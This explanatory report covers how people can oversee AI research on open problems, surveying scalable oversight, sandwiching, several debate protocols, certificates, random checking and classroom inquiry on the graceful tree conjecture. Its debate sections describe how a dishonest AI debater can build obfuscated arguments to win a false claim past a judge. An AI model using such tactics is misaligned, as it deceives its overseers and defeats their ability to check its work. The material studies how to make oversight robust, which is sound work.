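# Overseeing AI on problems where the overseer does not know the answer either

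## What it means to supervise work that has no answer key

Supervising a piece of work means deciding whether to accept, correct or reward it, and the overseer is the person or system that decides. An overseer usually has, or can get, an answer key, which is a known correct answer to check the work against. A teacher marking long division has an answer key, as does a company testing a chatbot on last year's exam questions. But a referee reviewing a proof of a previously unproved statement has no answer key, and neither does the head of a laboratory who receives the results of an experiment nobody has run before.

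AI systems now do a good deal of research, and much research has no answer key. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026. Here, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The human often has no known answer to check the output against. Teachers who assign unsolved problems, or who run courses in which students do real research, have faced a similar task for longer.

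### Who knows the answer

"The judge does not know the answer" can describe several different situations, and it matters a great deal which one a study puts its judges in.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) borrows an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model's training text contained far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a lot of outdated and debunked material. The right answer to many questions is therefore somewhere in that text, and the lay people have to get the model to produce it and then recognise it. They don't know the answer themselves, but the model is capable of giving it, in the paper's sense that some modest intervention, such as a few worked examples or a little further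 training, is enough to make it perform well.

On other questions, only the researcher running the study has the right answer. The judge and the AI try to work it out together.

Sometimes neither the judge nor the experimenter knows the answer, and the AI doesn't know it when it starts. This report is about that situation. Experiments on supervising AI have mostly not studied it, because experimenters need an answer key to measure how often judges are wrong.

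The experiment by Bowman and colleagues includes both of the situations that have an answer key. Their design, called sandwiching, starts from a task on which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts work with the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In their own trial, the researchers replaced the experts with stored answers to multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from exams in specialised subjects, and others were about short stories of about 5,000 words, which participants could not read in the five minutes they were given. The AI had the right answer to any question it would have answered correctly if simply asked, but for the questions it would have got wrong, often only the stored label was right.

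Bowman and colleagues give a good argument for taking such results seriously outside the laboratory. Their participants never see the answer key. They have a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no straightforward way to be certain of any decision, and the researchers expect everyone to be in that position with more capable systems. If a procedure works for these participants, it does not depend on the key.

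The argument is weaker than it looks for open problems, though, because such experiments can only use questions that somebody has already answered. Those may well be the questions on which it is easier to tell a right answer from a wrong one, in which case the measured error rate will be too low for open problems. Skilful questioning also helps the judge less when the AI has only a guess. If the AI knows the answer, the judge can ask the same thing in several ways and check whether the replies agree, but an AI that is guessing may just repeat the same guess, which leaves the judge to weigh its reasoning.

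People can be wrong in thinking that nobody knows the answer to a problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed status from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and some of these had been solved years earlier. An AI system that appears to solve such a problem may be drawing on a paper in its training text. An open problem is therefore best understood as one for which somebody has looked properly for an established answer and found none.

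### The same distinction in classrooms

Science educators have long sorted classroom investigations by how much the teacher gives students. *The Many Levels of Inquiry* (Bell and Banchi, 2008) describes a four-level continuum for elementary teachers and illustrates it with a fifth-grade unit on sinking and floating. *A Pandemic-Resilient Open-Inquiry Physical Science Lab Course Which Leverages the Maker Movement* (Bradbury and Pols, 2020) presents the same levels in a grid showing what is given and what is left open.

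| Level | Question | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation inquiry | teacher supplies | teacher supplies | teacher supplies |
| Structured inquiry | teacher supplies | teacher supplies | students find |
| Guided inquiry | teacher supplies | students devise | students find |
| Open inquiry | students choose | students devise | students find |

In a guided inquiry, for example, a class watches a can of ordinary soda sink and a can of diet soda float, and has to work out why. In an open inquiry, a child might ask whether an orange still floats without its peel.

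The grid records what the teacher supplies, not what the teacher knows. In the orange example, which is open inquiry, the teacher can easily know the answer. Bradbury and Pols describe a course at Amsterdam University College in which one project compared air pollution in apartments on the road side and the courtyard side of the student residence. That was also open inquiry, but the instructors had no figures to mark it against. They could discuss the plan, help with the analysis and ask whether the conclusions followed. A lesson on a famous unsolved problem may count as guided inquiry because the teacher supplies the question, even though the teacher doesn't know the answer.

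Studies use the labels for inquiry differently, so comparing studies by label can mislead. Coyte (2023), in *Staff goals, challenges, and use of student inquiry in undergraduate bioscience teaching laboratories*, uses a scale on which staff still provide the problem in "open inquiry" and students choose their own in "authentic inquiry". The scale usefully has a separate column for whether teaching staff know the outcome. Coyte also surveyed 79 people who ran undergraduate bioscience practicals at UK universities. Three quarters said they knew the expected outcome in 76–100% of their sessions, and another 17% said they knew it in 51–75%. The sample is small and the staff volunteered, but it would be surprising if staff in teaching laboratories elsewhere usually didn't know the outcome. Much of what education research has found about inquiry therefore probably concerns teachers who already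 knew the answer.

*Increasing access for biochemistry research in undergraduate education* (Provost, 2022) defines a course-based undergraduate research experience, or CURE, as research built into a course, where neither the instructor nor the students know the outcome. Provost contrasts this with an "inquiry mode", where the instructor knows the outcome and the students do not. In the courses Provost helped to organise, students work on malate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that is cheap to test and easy to purify. They read the literature, form a hypothesis about a natural or altered version of the enzyme, and run the experiments. For some human versions, almost nobody has measured how fast the enzyme works, so there is no published value to look up.

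Provost's definition includes cases where the instructor doesn't know the answer but a specialist could easily supply it. *There're CRISPRs in My Yogurt*, an account of another such course, adds the requirement that the scientific community at large not know the result either. Only this stricter definition limits the class to questions whose answers nobody knows.

Open-ended problems are also easy to confuse with open problems. An open-ended problem allows several methods or several answers. *How does mathematical modeling competency affect the creativity of middle school students?* describes open-ended questions as ones that let students respond in different ways. "Draw a rectangle with an area of 24 square centimetres" is open-ended, and any teacher can mark it. An open problem may have a single correct answer, yes or no, that no one has been able to establish.

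### Scalable oversight and its methods

Bodkin and colleagues trace the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, where it meant making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis to ability, defining it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The term now also covers the methods for doing this, and this report uses it in that sense.

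These definitions describe different problems. An overseer short of time could check any one piece of work but not all of it, and Bodkin and colleagues think this shortage will overwhelm human review long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. An overseer short of ability could not check the work however much time they had. Both problems differ from lacking an answer key. A pocket calculator outperforms its owner on sums whose answers are not in doubt, while a professor may be unable to mark an answer to an open problem even when it comes from a much weaker student.

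A non-expert judge is a person or a weaker model that must pick the right answer but can't work it out alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to this judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions the system, with no opponent to point out what it has left out.

Both methods work differently without an answer key. An experimenter who has the key can deliberately assign an AI system the wrong answer and count how often the judge accepts it. On an open problem, nobody can make that assignment, and both debaters may be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues state that there is no documented case of leading AI companies using such protocols in production.

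### An answer that a child can check

An overseer can sometimes judge work without an answer key. One example is a puzzle about trees. In mathematics, a tree is a network of nodes joined by edges, with exactly one route between any two nodes. A tree with *n* edges has *n* + 1 nodes. A labeling of the tree is graceful if each node gets a different whole number from 0 to *n* and the differences between joined nodes are the numbers from 1 to *n*, each occurring once.

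The simplest trees are paths, with the nodes in a row. Label a path of four nodes 0, 3, 1, 2. The differences are 3, 2 and 1, so the labelling is graceful, and a child can confirm this by subtraction. Okechukwu (2026), in *Graceful supertrees with at most 2m − diam(T) edges*, considers a path of five nodes labelled 4, 0, 5, 2, 3. The labels are all different, and so are the differences (4, 5, 3 and 1), but the labelling isn't graceful because a path with four edges may use no number above 4, and the difference 2 is missing. The labels 3, 2, 0, 4, 1 do work, with differences 1, 2, 4 and 3. A child can accept or reject each of these proposals without having a list of correct labellings or knowing how to find one. Teachers have given graceful labelling to schoolchildren as a real unsolved problem.

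Some open research problems also have this property. *FrontierMath*, a collection of mathematical tests for AI from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes open problems chosen so that a computer program can check a proposed solution, even though none was known when the problem was set. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is hard, but a computer can easily check one by comparing its rows.

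The claim that every path has a graceful labelling, however long the path, is harder to check. To prove it for a path with *n* edges, we can number the nodes in a zigzag, as 0, *n*, 1, *n* − 1, 2, and so on. The step from *k* up to *n* − *k* gives the difference *n* − 2*k*, and the next step, down to *k* + 1, gives *n* − 2*k* − 1. The differences therefore fall by one at each step, from *n* to 1, so every path is graceful. An overseer has to follow an argument like this to check the claim, because doing the subtractions on particular paths would never cover all of them.

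The graceful tree conjecture is the corresponding claim that every tree has a graceful labelling. It dates from the 1960s. Niu (2026), in *Graceful labelings of spiders with three-edge legs and pendant leaves at the center*, attributes it to Gerhard Ringel and Anton Kotzig in 1964, while *On the gracesize of trees* (2025) notes that it is usually credited to Alexander Rosa. Niu also reports that a computer check has confirmed it for every tree with at most 35 nodes, but this does not prove it for the infinitely many larger trees.

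A single tree without a graceful labelling would refute the conjecture, but an overseer could not confirm such a tree just by subtracting labels, because the claim would be that every placement of the labels fails. A tree with *n* edges allows (*n* + 1)! placements. That is 24 for the path of four nodes and a 42-digit number for a tree of 36 nodes, the smallest size at which a counterexample could still exist. A clever program can skip most of these placements, but the overseer then has to trust the program or find a way to check it.

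The conjecture appears to be still open in early December 2026. Okechukwu wrote in November that it "remains open", and proved the weaker result that any tree with *m* edges is contained in a graceful tree with at most 2*m* − *d* edges, where *d* is the length of the longest path in the original tree. *On the 0-Rotatability of Regular Spider Trees of Leg Length 4* (2026), from the same month, also treats the statement as a conjecture. It proves that in any tree made of four-edge legs joined at a centre, every node can be labelled 0 in some graceful labelling. If an AI system produced a proof for all trees, its overseer could try the construction on a few hundred small ones. This might well expose a mistake, but if it didn't, the overseer would still have to read the proof.

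## What can be checked in theory without knowing the answer

A graceful labelling of a tree is a certificate, meaning evidence that settles a question for anyone who runs a routine test on it. The factors of a large number are another. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, and nobody has announced its factors. But anyone given two candidate factors could multiply them on a laptop and immediately see whether the product was RSA-2048. An overseer can therefore check a certificate without having an answer key or trusting whoever found the certificate.

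Computer scientists make this gap between finding and checking precise by counting steps. A procedure takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Does this tree have a graceful labelling?" is in NP, and the certificate for a "yes" answer is the labelling itself.

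Nobody knows whether the two classes differ, though most researchers think they do. The question has been open since 1971, as Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. A few days after Maier's piece, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still described a solution as a possibility.

If an AI system finds a graceful labelling of a tree, it can give the overseer the labelling to check, but if it reports that the tree has none, there may be no short certificate to give. A formal proof can sometimes serve as the certificate, since a computer can check each step. A proof in ordinary prose only helps readers who can follow it, and a conclusion drawn from a hundred imperfect experiments has no certificate.

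### Checking a few places at random

An overseer who can't check everything can check a few parts at random. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when this is enough for one person questioning one AI system. In their example, the AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and compares the relevant entries with fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI writes. The organiser repeats the check up to a set number of times, rejecting the schedule at the first failure and accepting it if every check passes.

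Random checking works badly when the mistake is in a single place. With 20 requirements and one conflict, a random check misses the conflict 95% of the time, and the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Checking all 20 in turn would be quicker. Extra checks also make it more likely that a correct schedule is rejected. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of a hundred, a correct schedule has only about a 55% chance of passing all 59.

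Random checks work much better when a wrong answer contains errors almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues mention such a test for matrix multiplication, in which two square grids of numbers combine to give a third. The overseer multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and compares the results. This takes far less work than multiplying the grids and exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so five independent checks miss a wrong product at most one time in 32. However, each kind of task needs its own test, with a proof that it catches errors at a known rate, and no such test is known for most open problems.

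### How debate extends the idea

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to check answers to questions that have no short certificate. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

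"AI Safety via Debate" gives the everyday example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objections until one of them has nothing left to add, without ever listing everything relevant to the two places. The judge only has to rule on the last point.

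Each extra move allows a more complicated kind of claim. The judge in this table is a procedure that runs in polynomial time.

| Moves | Form of the claim | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the judge tests it directly | this labelling is graceful | P |
| one | there is an *x* | this tree has a graceful labelling | NP |
| two | there is an *x* such that, for all *y* | some 36-node tree has no graceful labelling | Σ₂P |
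| polynomially many | there is, for all, there is, and so on | the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go | PSPACE |

In the two-move example, Alice names a tree with 36 nodes. Bob replies with a labelling of that tree, and the judge does the subtractions. Alice loses if the labelling is graceful, but if she has found a real counterexample, every labelling Bob could offer will fail. The judge never has to go through all the possible placements, whose number has 42 digits.

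PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Debate can settle these questions because Alice and Bob can keep halving a long computation. Alice states the result and the contents of the memory at the halfway point. If the result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, so Bob picks a half and Alice states the contents of the memory at its midpoint. After about 30 halvings, a computation of a billion steps is reduced to a single step, which the judge checks.

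Irving and colleagues use the same trick to count prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must then split the count, and she gives 15 for the numbers up to 50, which is right, and 11 for the rest, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half. After a few more splits, Alice has to claim, say, that 91 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers along the way and find that 91 is 7 times 13.

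*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge needs to read. One debater, Alice, writes out a whole calculation, and the other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he says doesn't follow from its inputs. For a calculation of a million yes-or-no steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. The paper proves that for every question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

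### What the argument assumes

These results depend on a judge who never gets the final step wrong. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be that reliable. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater claims that a particular lemma is the first mistake. The debate narrows until the judge must rule on one small inference full of unfamiliar terms. A person can sometimes do this from the logical form alone, but might also miss a hidden flaw or hold a false belief that no argument changes.

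The results also depend on an honest debater with unlimited computing power, who finds a winning reply whenever one exists. In the tree example, Bob must find a graceful labelling of any tree that has one. If the labelling exists but Bob's search fails, Alice wins with a false claim even though the judge made no mistake. Bob's search will often fail this way on open problems, because they would probably not be open if good replies were easy to find.

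Debaters could also admit that they don't know the answer, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who successfully argues that this ignorance is justified. Suppose the question is who wins a certain game, and the debate may last only 100 moves. Alice can answer that the game will go on too long to tell. Bob then plays to finish it quickly while Alice plays to delay. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice was right. An overseer would notice debaters who always pleaded ignorance, but might not notice when a debater answered confidently and should have admitted ignorance, if the opponent couldn't show this.

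### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges, on questions that included physics puzzles. They changed the rules to stop evasive answers, ambiguous wording and misleading implications. The remaining problem was that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater could find. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

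A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a number that a fast test shows is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater defending the claim that it is prime picks a number *X* and states that there is no factor up to *X* and none above *X*, other than 1 and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but repeatedly identifying the false one would amount to factoring the number, so the honest debater guesses. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range again, and the debate almost always ends on a small range that contains no factor, so the judge checks this last claim and finds it true.

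Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. The physics arguments worried them more. To construct one, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks and argues for related sub-claims that would support the wrong answer and that each have about an even chance of being true. If ten such sub-claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about one in 1,000, but nobody in the debate can say which are false.

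Honest arguments can look just like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out some honest physics arguments and had about 30 statements in each before they were halfway through. A mistake in any one of many statements could have invalidated the conclusion, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single statement. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who thinks it is probably sound, and another who thinks it probably isn't.

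They conclude that an overseer can rely on such a debate only when a random search would find the flaw. The argument must be short enough to search, or robust enough that it can fail only if many of its parts are wrong. Limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the guarantee from the complexity class PSPACE to MA. MA contains the questions where every "yes" has a written proof that a fast checker with access to random numbers can verify, which is close to what certificates already provide.

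Debate is less promising for open problems than for these examples. In the RSA case, the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false. When two AI systems debate a question that nobody has answered, the one on the right side may have no independent reason to believe it is right, and may concede to an argument whose flaw it can't find.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

One way around the problem is to require debaters to write out their full argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates of this kind in which the side arguing for the correct answer does better even with limited computing time. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

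*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns rewards mainly by predicting the direction of Bob's errors. The method first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in one of the method's central definitions.

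Suppose Alice presents ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way among ten further sub-claims, Bob's error falls to about one point. An obfuscated argument therefore gains Alice very little, because she would need to know where the flaw is to exploit Bob's estimates.

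A truthful Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer every sub-question in the breakdown correctly and the argument is stable. In a stable argument, small errors in the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a fixed number. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

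Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, one sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to switch sides. So *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. For a mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the proof certain to fail if the errors never coincide.

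Even when the argument is unstable, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low with computing power comparable to hers, provided that each claim splits into only a few pieces. The method therefore errs towards rejecting true claims, and will reject any that lack a stable argument. It would probably reject many proofs of open problems in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply formal proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use the protocol for fuzzier evidence.

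*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob may pick a sub-claim to dispute or object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If Alice claims that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion, one bad paper would overturn it, and Bob wins by pointing this out. If she claims that two thirds support it and the conclusion is false, Bob has at least a one in four chance of hitting a false sub-claim by picking a supporting paper at random. Over three levels of such claims, Bob catches a lie at least once in 64 debates on average, whereas an exhaustive search would cover 99³, or nearly a million, sub-claims.

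This guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. The difference matters to an overseer who has one open problem to decide. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Under these rules, there is no shortcut for checking a long proof in which every step counts.

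### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

Debate is also meant to train AI systems. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argued that earlier theory shows only that a judge could certify a right answer, not that a model can learn to give right answers from the judge's verdicts. In their set-up, the debaters don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge, and they are never told the right answers. An AI system training on open problems would be in much the same situation.

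In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and Alice can use either of two arguments. With the first, the judge reaches the right verdict whatever Bob replies, and with the second, the judge adopts whatever answer Bob names. Suppose Alice starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and Bob agrees. The judge approves, so Alice has no reason to change anything, and the answer stays wrong permanently. With a random start, this happens one time in four.

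Bob has no incentive to object in this example because earlier theory scores him by the worst case, in which he loses every round whatever happens. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the rounds that Bob could have won. Bob then contests every weak argument, and Alice gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average. But Lechner and colleagues also construct an example where this scoring can still leave half the answers wrong, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

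Judging errors can do more damage when training debaters than in ordinary learning. When a model learns from labelled examples, its error rate can settle near the share of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues construct classes of questions that debaters can learn from a perfect judge while making at most *d* mistakes, but where *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. Their examples are small and artificial, and they don't establish that real training has this problem. The problem also doesn't affect an overseer who only wants to accept or reject one answer. But when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts, a guarantee proved for the judge may not hold for the model.

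### Scoring an AI by what experts can rule out

Sometimes an overseer only needs to know how often an AI system is right. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate this when no expert can answer the questions. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but able to rule out heart disease. For each multiple-choice question with *K* options, the researchers pick one option at random and ask a specialist in the relevant field whether it is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the right answer, and otherwise they have one wrong option. Because they picked it at random, it is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones.

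Let *A* be the AI's accuracy. It answers wrongly with probability 1 − *A*, and a wrong answer coincides with the ruled-out option with probability 1/(*K* − 1). The share of questions on which the AI picks the ruled-out option is therefore *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

With four options and *q* = 0.1, the accuracy is 0.7, while the rate at which the AI avoids the ruled-out option is 0.9. Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of the avoidance rate and get the same accuracy.

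The estimate is less precise than one from an answer key. At 70% accuracy, matching the precision of 100 known answers takes about 386 ruled-out options when each question has four options, and about 1,240 when each has ten.

The estimate depends heavily on the specialists choosing at random which wrong option to rule out. If they rule out whichever looks most absurd, the AI will probably avoid it too, and its estimated accuracy could reach 100% however many questions it gets wrong. Mistakes by the specialists can also distort the estimate. If they rule out the correct answer in 5% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, an AI with 70% accuracy appears to have 61%. If the AI is still 70% accurate overall but gets all of those questions wrong, it appears to have 75%.

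This is one of the few methods that can measure accuracy on questions whose answers nobody knows. But it needs a list of options that contains the right answer, and open problems rarely have such a list. It also scores the system over a batch of questions, so the overseer can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

### Scoring people by their predictions of one another

Another approach compares people's answers with each other. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the psychologist Drazen Prelec asked each respondent for their own answer and for the share of the others they expected to give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

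The scoring relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who holds a view tends to think it is more common than people who don't hold it think, and so expects its actual share of answers to be higher than the group's average prediction. Prelec proved that under this scoring, in a large enough group with shared background beliefs, answering honestly is each person's best choice if everyone else answers honestly.

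Comparing an answer's actual share with its predicted share can also sometimes identify the right answer when the majority is wrong. Prelec and two colleagues later used the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which many people believe, though the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% answer yes and predict that 90% will agree, while 35% answer no and predict that 70% will say yes, because they know it is a common mistake. The geometric average of the predictions for "no" is then about 15%, against an actual share of 35%, so "no" scores 0.87 and "yes" scores −0.24. The minority's answer scores higher because its members know things the majority does not, including how the majority will answer.

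Prelec's method looks for answers that are more common than people predicted, and a shared error removes that signal. If nobody has heard of Harrisburg, everyone says Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predicts that everyone else will too, so the replies don't reveal the mistake. A mistaken minority that knows it is outnumbered can even win, because its answer will also be more common than people predicted. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share errors, since they learned from the same text. The method rewards people for reporting what they believe, but on an open problem the experts may all believe the same wrong thing. If we polled computer scientists on P versus NP, most would answer that the classes differ and predict that most of their colleagues would agree, so we would only learn what the field expects, which we already knew.

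## Case studies of classes working on unsolved problems

In 1818 Joseph Jacotot, a lecturer in French literature at the University of Louvain, had to teach students who knew no French, and he knew no Flemish. He gave them a bilingual edition of *Télémaque*, a popular French novel, and told them to work out the French from the Flemish translation. By his account, they were soon writing good essays in French. The philosopher Jacques Rancière retold the story in *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1991). Citton (2010), in an essay on the book that shares its title, adds that Jacotot went on to teach piano and chemistry, though he was competent in neither, and that it worked, "or so we are told".

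Rancière concluded from this that a teacher who doesn't know a subject can't verify what a student has found, but can verify that the student has searched. In a passage in *Ignorant teaching and emancipation* (2014), he adds that to do this "one must know what seeking or researching means". An overseer of an open problem is in much the same position, so it matters whether checking the search is enough.

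Jacotot's success at Louvain is weak evidence that a teacher can oversee work on an unsolved problem by checking only the students' effort. His students had a translation of each French sentence, and Jacotot knew French, so he could judge their essays. Daniel Süri, in *Le Maître ignorant en savait trop* ("The ignorant schoolmaster knew too much"), notes that some of the students already understood French and thinks they very probably helped the others to write. Süri also quotes Jacotot's advice to treat inattention as the only cause of a student's mistakes. This is reasonable advice if an attentive student can find the right answer in a book. But people can work attentively on an open problem for years and still be wrong, and a teacher who checks only their effort won't notice.

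### Ten children and the graceful tree conjecture

*Beyond Problem-Solving* (O'Dell, 2017) describes ten children working on the graceful tree conjecture, which nobody had solved. The children were in grades 4 and 5, roughly nine to eleven years old, at an after-school programme in the American Midwest. They met for seven sessions of about 40 minutes over three weeks, though two of them missed three sessions. Six sessions were on the conjecture, and the seventh introduced another problem.

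The children moved numbered chips around large drawings of trees until no two pairs of joined nodes differed by the same amount. O'Dell numbered the nodes from 1 instead of 0, but adding 1 to every label leaves the differences unchanged.

O'Dell told the children that nobody had solved the problem. This was true of the conjecture, but every tree on the worksheets belonged to a family that mathematicians had already solved, and she knew how to label each one. The children didn't have her answers, but they could check any labelling by subtraction.

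They began with stars, in which every outer node is joined to a single centre. All ten found a pattern. Nine put 1 in the centre and the remaining numbers around it, while a boy whom O'Dell calls Trevor put the largest number in the centre. Both patterns work for a star of any size.

Three children described a pattern for paths. Becca, a fourth-grader, took a path of six nodes and wrote the differences 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 along its edges. She labelled the top node 1, then alternately added and subtracted the differences: 1 + 5 = 6, 6 − 4 = 2, 2 + 3 = 5, 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4. Her labels 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4 are each 1 higher than those in the zigzag mathematicians use to prove that every path is graceful.

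Becca then adapted her method to caterpillars, which are paths with extra legs, and shared it with two girls at her table. One of their trees had two joined centres with three legs each. They labelled the left centre 8 and its legs 1, 2 and 3, and the right centre 4 and its legs 7, 6 and 5. The differences along the edges run from 7 down to 1, so the labelling is graceful. Three other children found the pattern for the edges of caterpillars but seem to have placed the node labels by trial and error.

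None of the five children who tried the last family, comets, found a pattern, though they had little time. Becca used her old method for about five minutes and then said she needed a new one. The method had worked on paths and caterpillars, so she had no warning that it would fail on comets, but she could tell that it had by subtracting. This check worked only if she did it carefully, though, and she left a wrong number on the first comet on the sheet.

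### Showing that a pattern always works

The children were much better at finding patterns than at explaining why the patterns worked. O'Dell used an existing classification that divides pupils' justifications of mathematical claims into appeals to authority, examples and general arguments. The children had no rule from a teacher or textbook to appeal to, so they mostly pointed to a tree they had already labelled.

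Only a few of the pupils attempted a general argument, and only for stars. Alia said that the differences would all be different because she was subtracting the middle number from the outside numbers, and the outside numbers were all different. This is most of a proof, because if the centre of a star with *m* nodes is 1, the outer labels run from 2 to *m*, and subtracting 1 from each gives every number from 1 to *m* − 1 exactly once. But Alia illustrated her argument with a 6 in the centre, and didn't explain why the centre had to be the smallest or largest number. Another girl, Bernice, could say only that there would always be a 1 in the middle.

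O'Dell saw how hard the children found this and was short of time, so she didn't press them to justify their patterns for the other trees. This meant nobody gave an argument for Becca's method, the most ambitious result of the sessions. O'Dell could tell it was correct because she knew the mathematics. An overseer without that knowledge would have seen a method that worked on every path and caterpillar the girls tried, but then failed on comets.

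The children also sometimes rejected answers they could have checked. O'Dell asked Trevor to explain his pattern for stars, and before he did, Bernice said it would be wrong. After he explained it, Joella still denied that stars could have two patterns. A few subtractions would have shown that Trevor was right, but these children apparently expected a mathematics problem to have only one right answer, and they already had one. By the end of the discussion, the group seemed to accept his pattern.

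### Looking for someone who knows

Several children didn't believe that the problem had no known answer. In the fourth session, Trevor said Google knew it. In the fifth, Alia reasoned that whoever made up the problem must know the answer, and then suggested finding a mathematician to tell them. In the last session, Trevor wanted to know when they would find out.

The children were wrong to suspect that the adults knew the answer to the conjecture, but the adults did know the answers to the worksheets. When Joella asked a visiting professor whether she knew how to do the tree in front of them, the professor said she did. A child who is told that nobody knows the answer has some reason to be suspicious when adults recognise right answers to every task.

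Edward and Hector saw that the real difficulty was checking an answer. Edward asked how anyone would know whether an answer was correct, and Hector asked O'Dell how she would know. She replied that the children would have to justify their answers. They didn't ask what she meant, and most of them had already shown that they couldn't do this.

The last session shows how easily a mistake can look like a discovery. O'Dell introduced the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The children looked for a number that didn't, and Bernice thought 7 was one. As O'Dell transcribed it, her list ended 26, 13, 38, but 13 should be followed by 40. O'Dell told her to keep going because no number had repeated yet.

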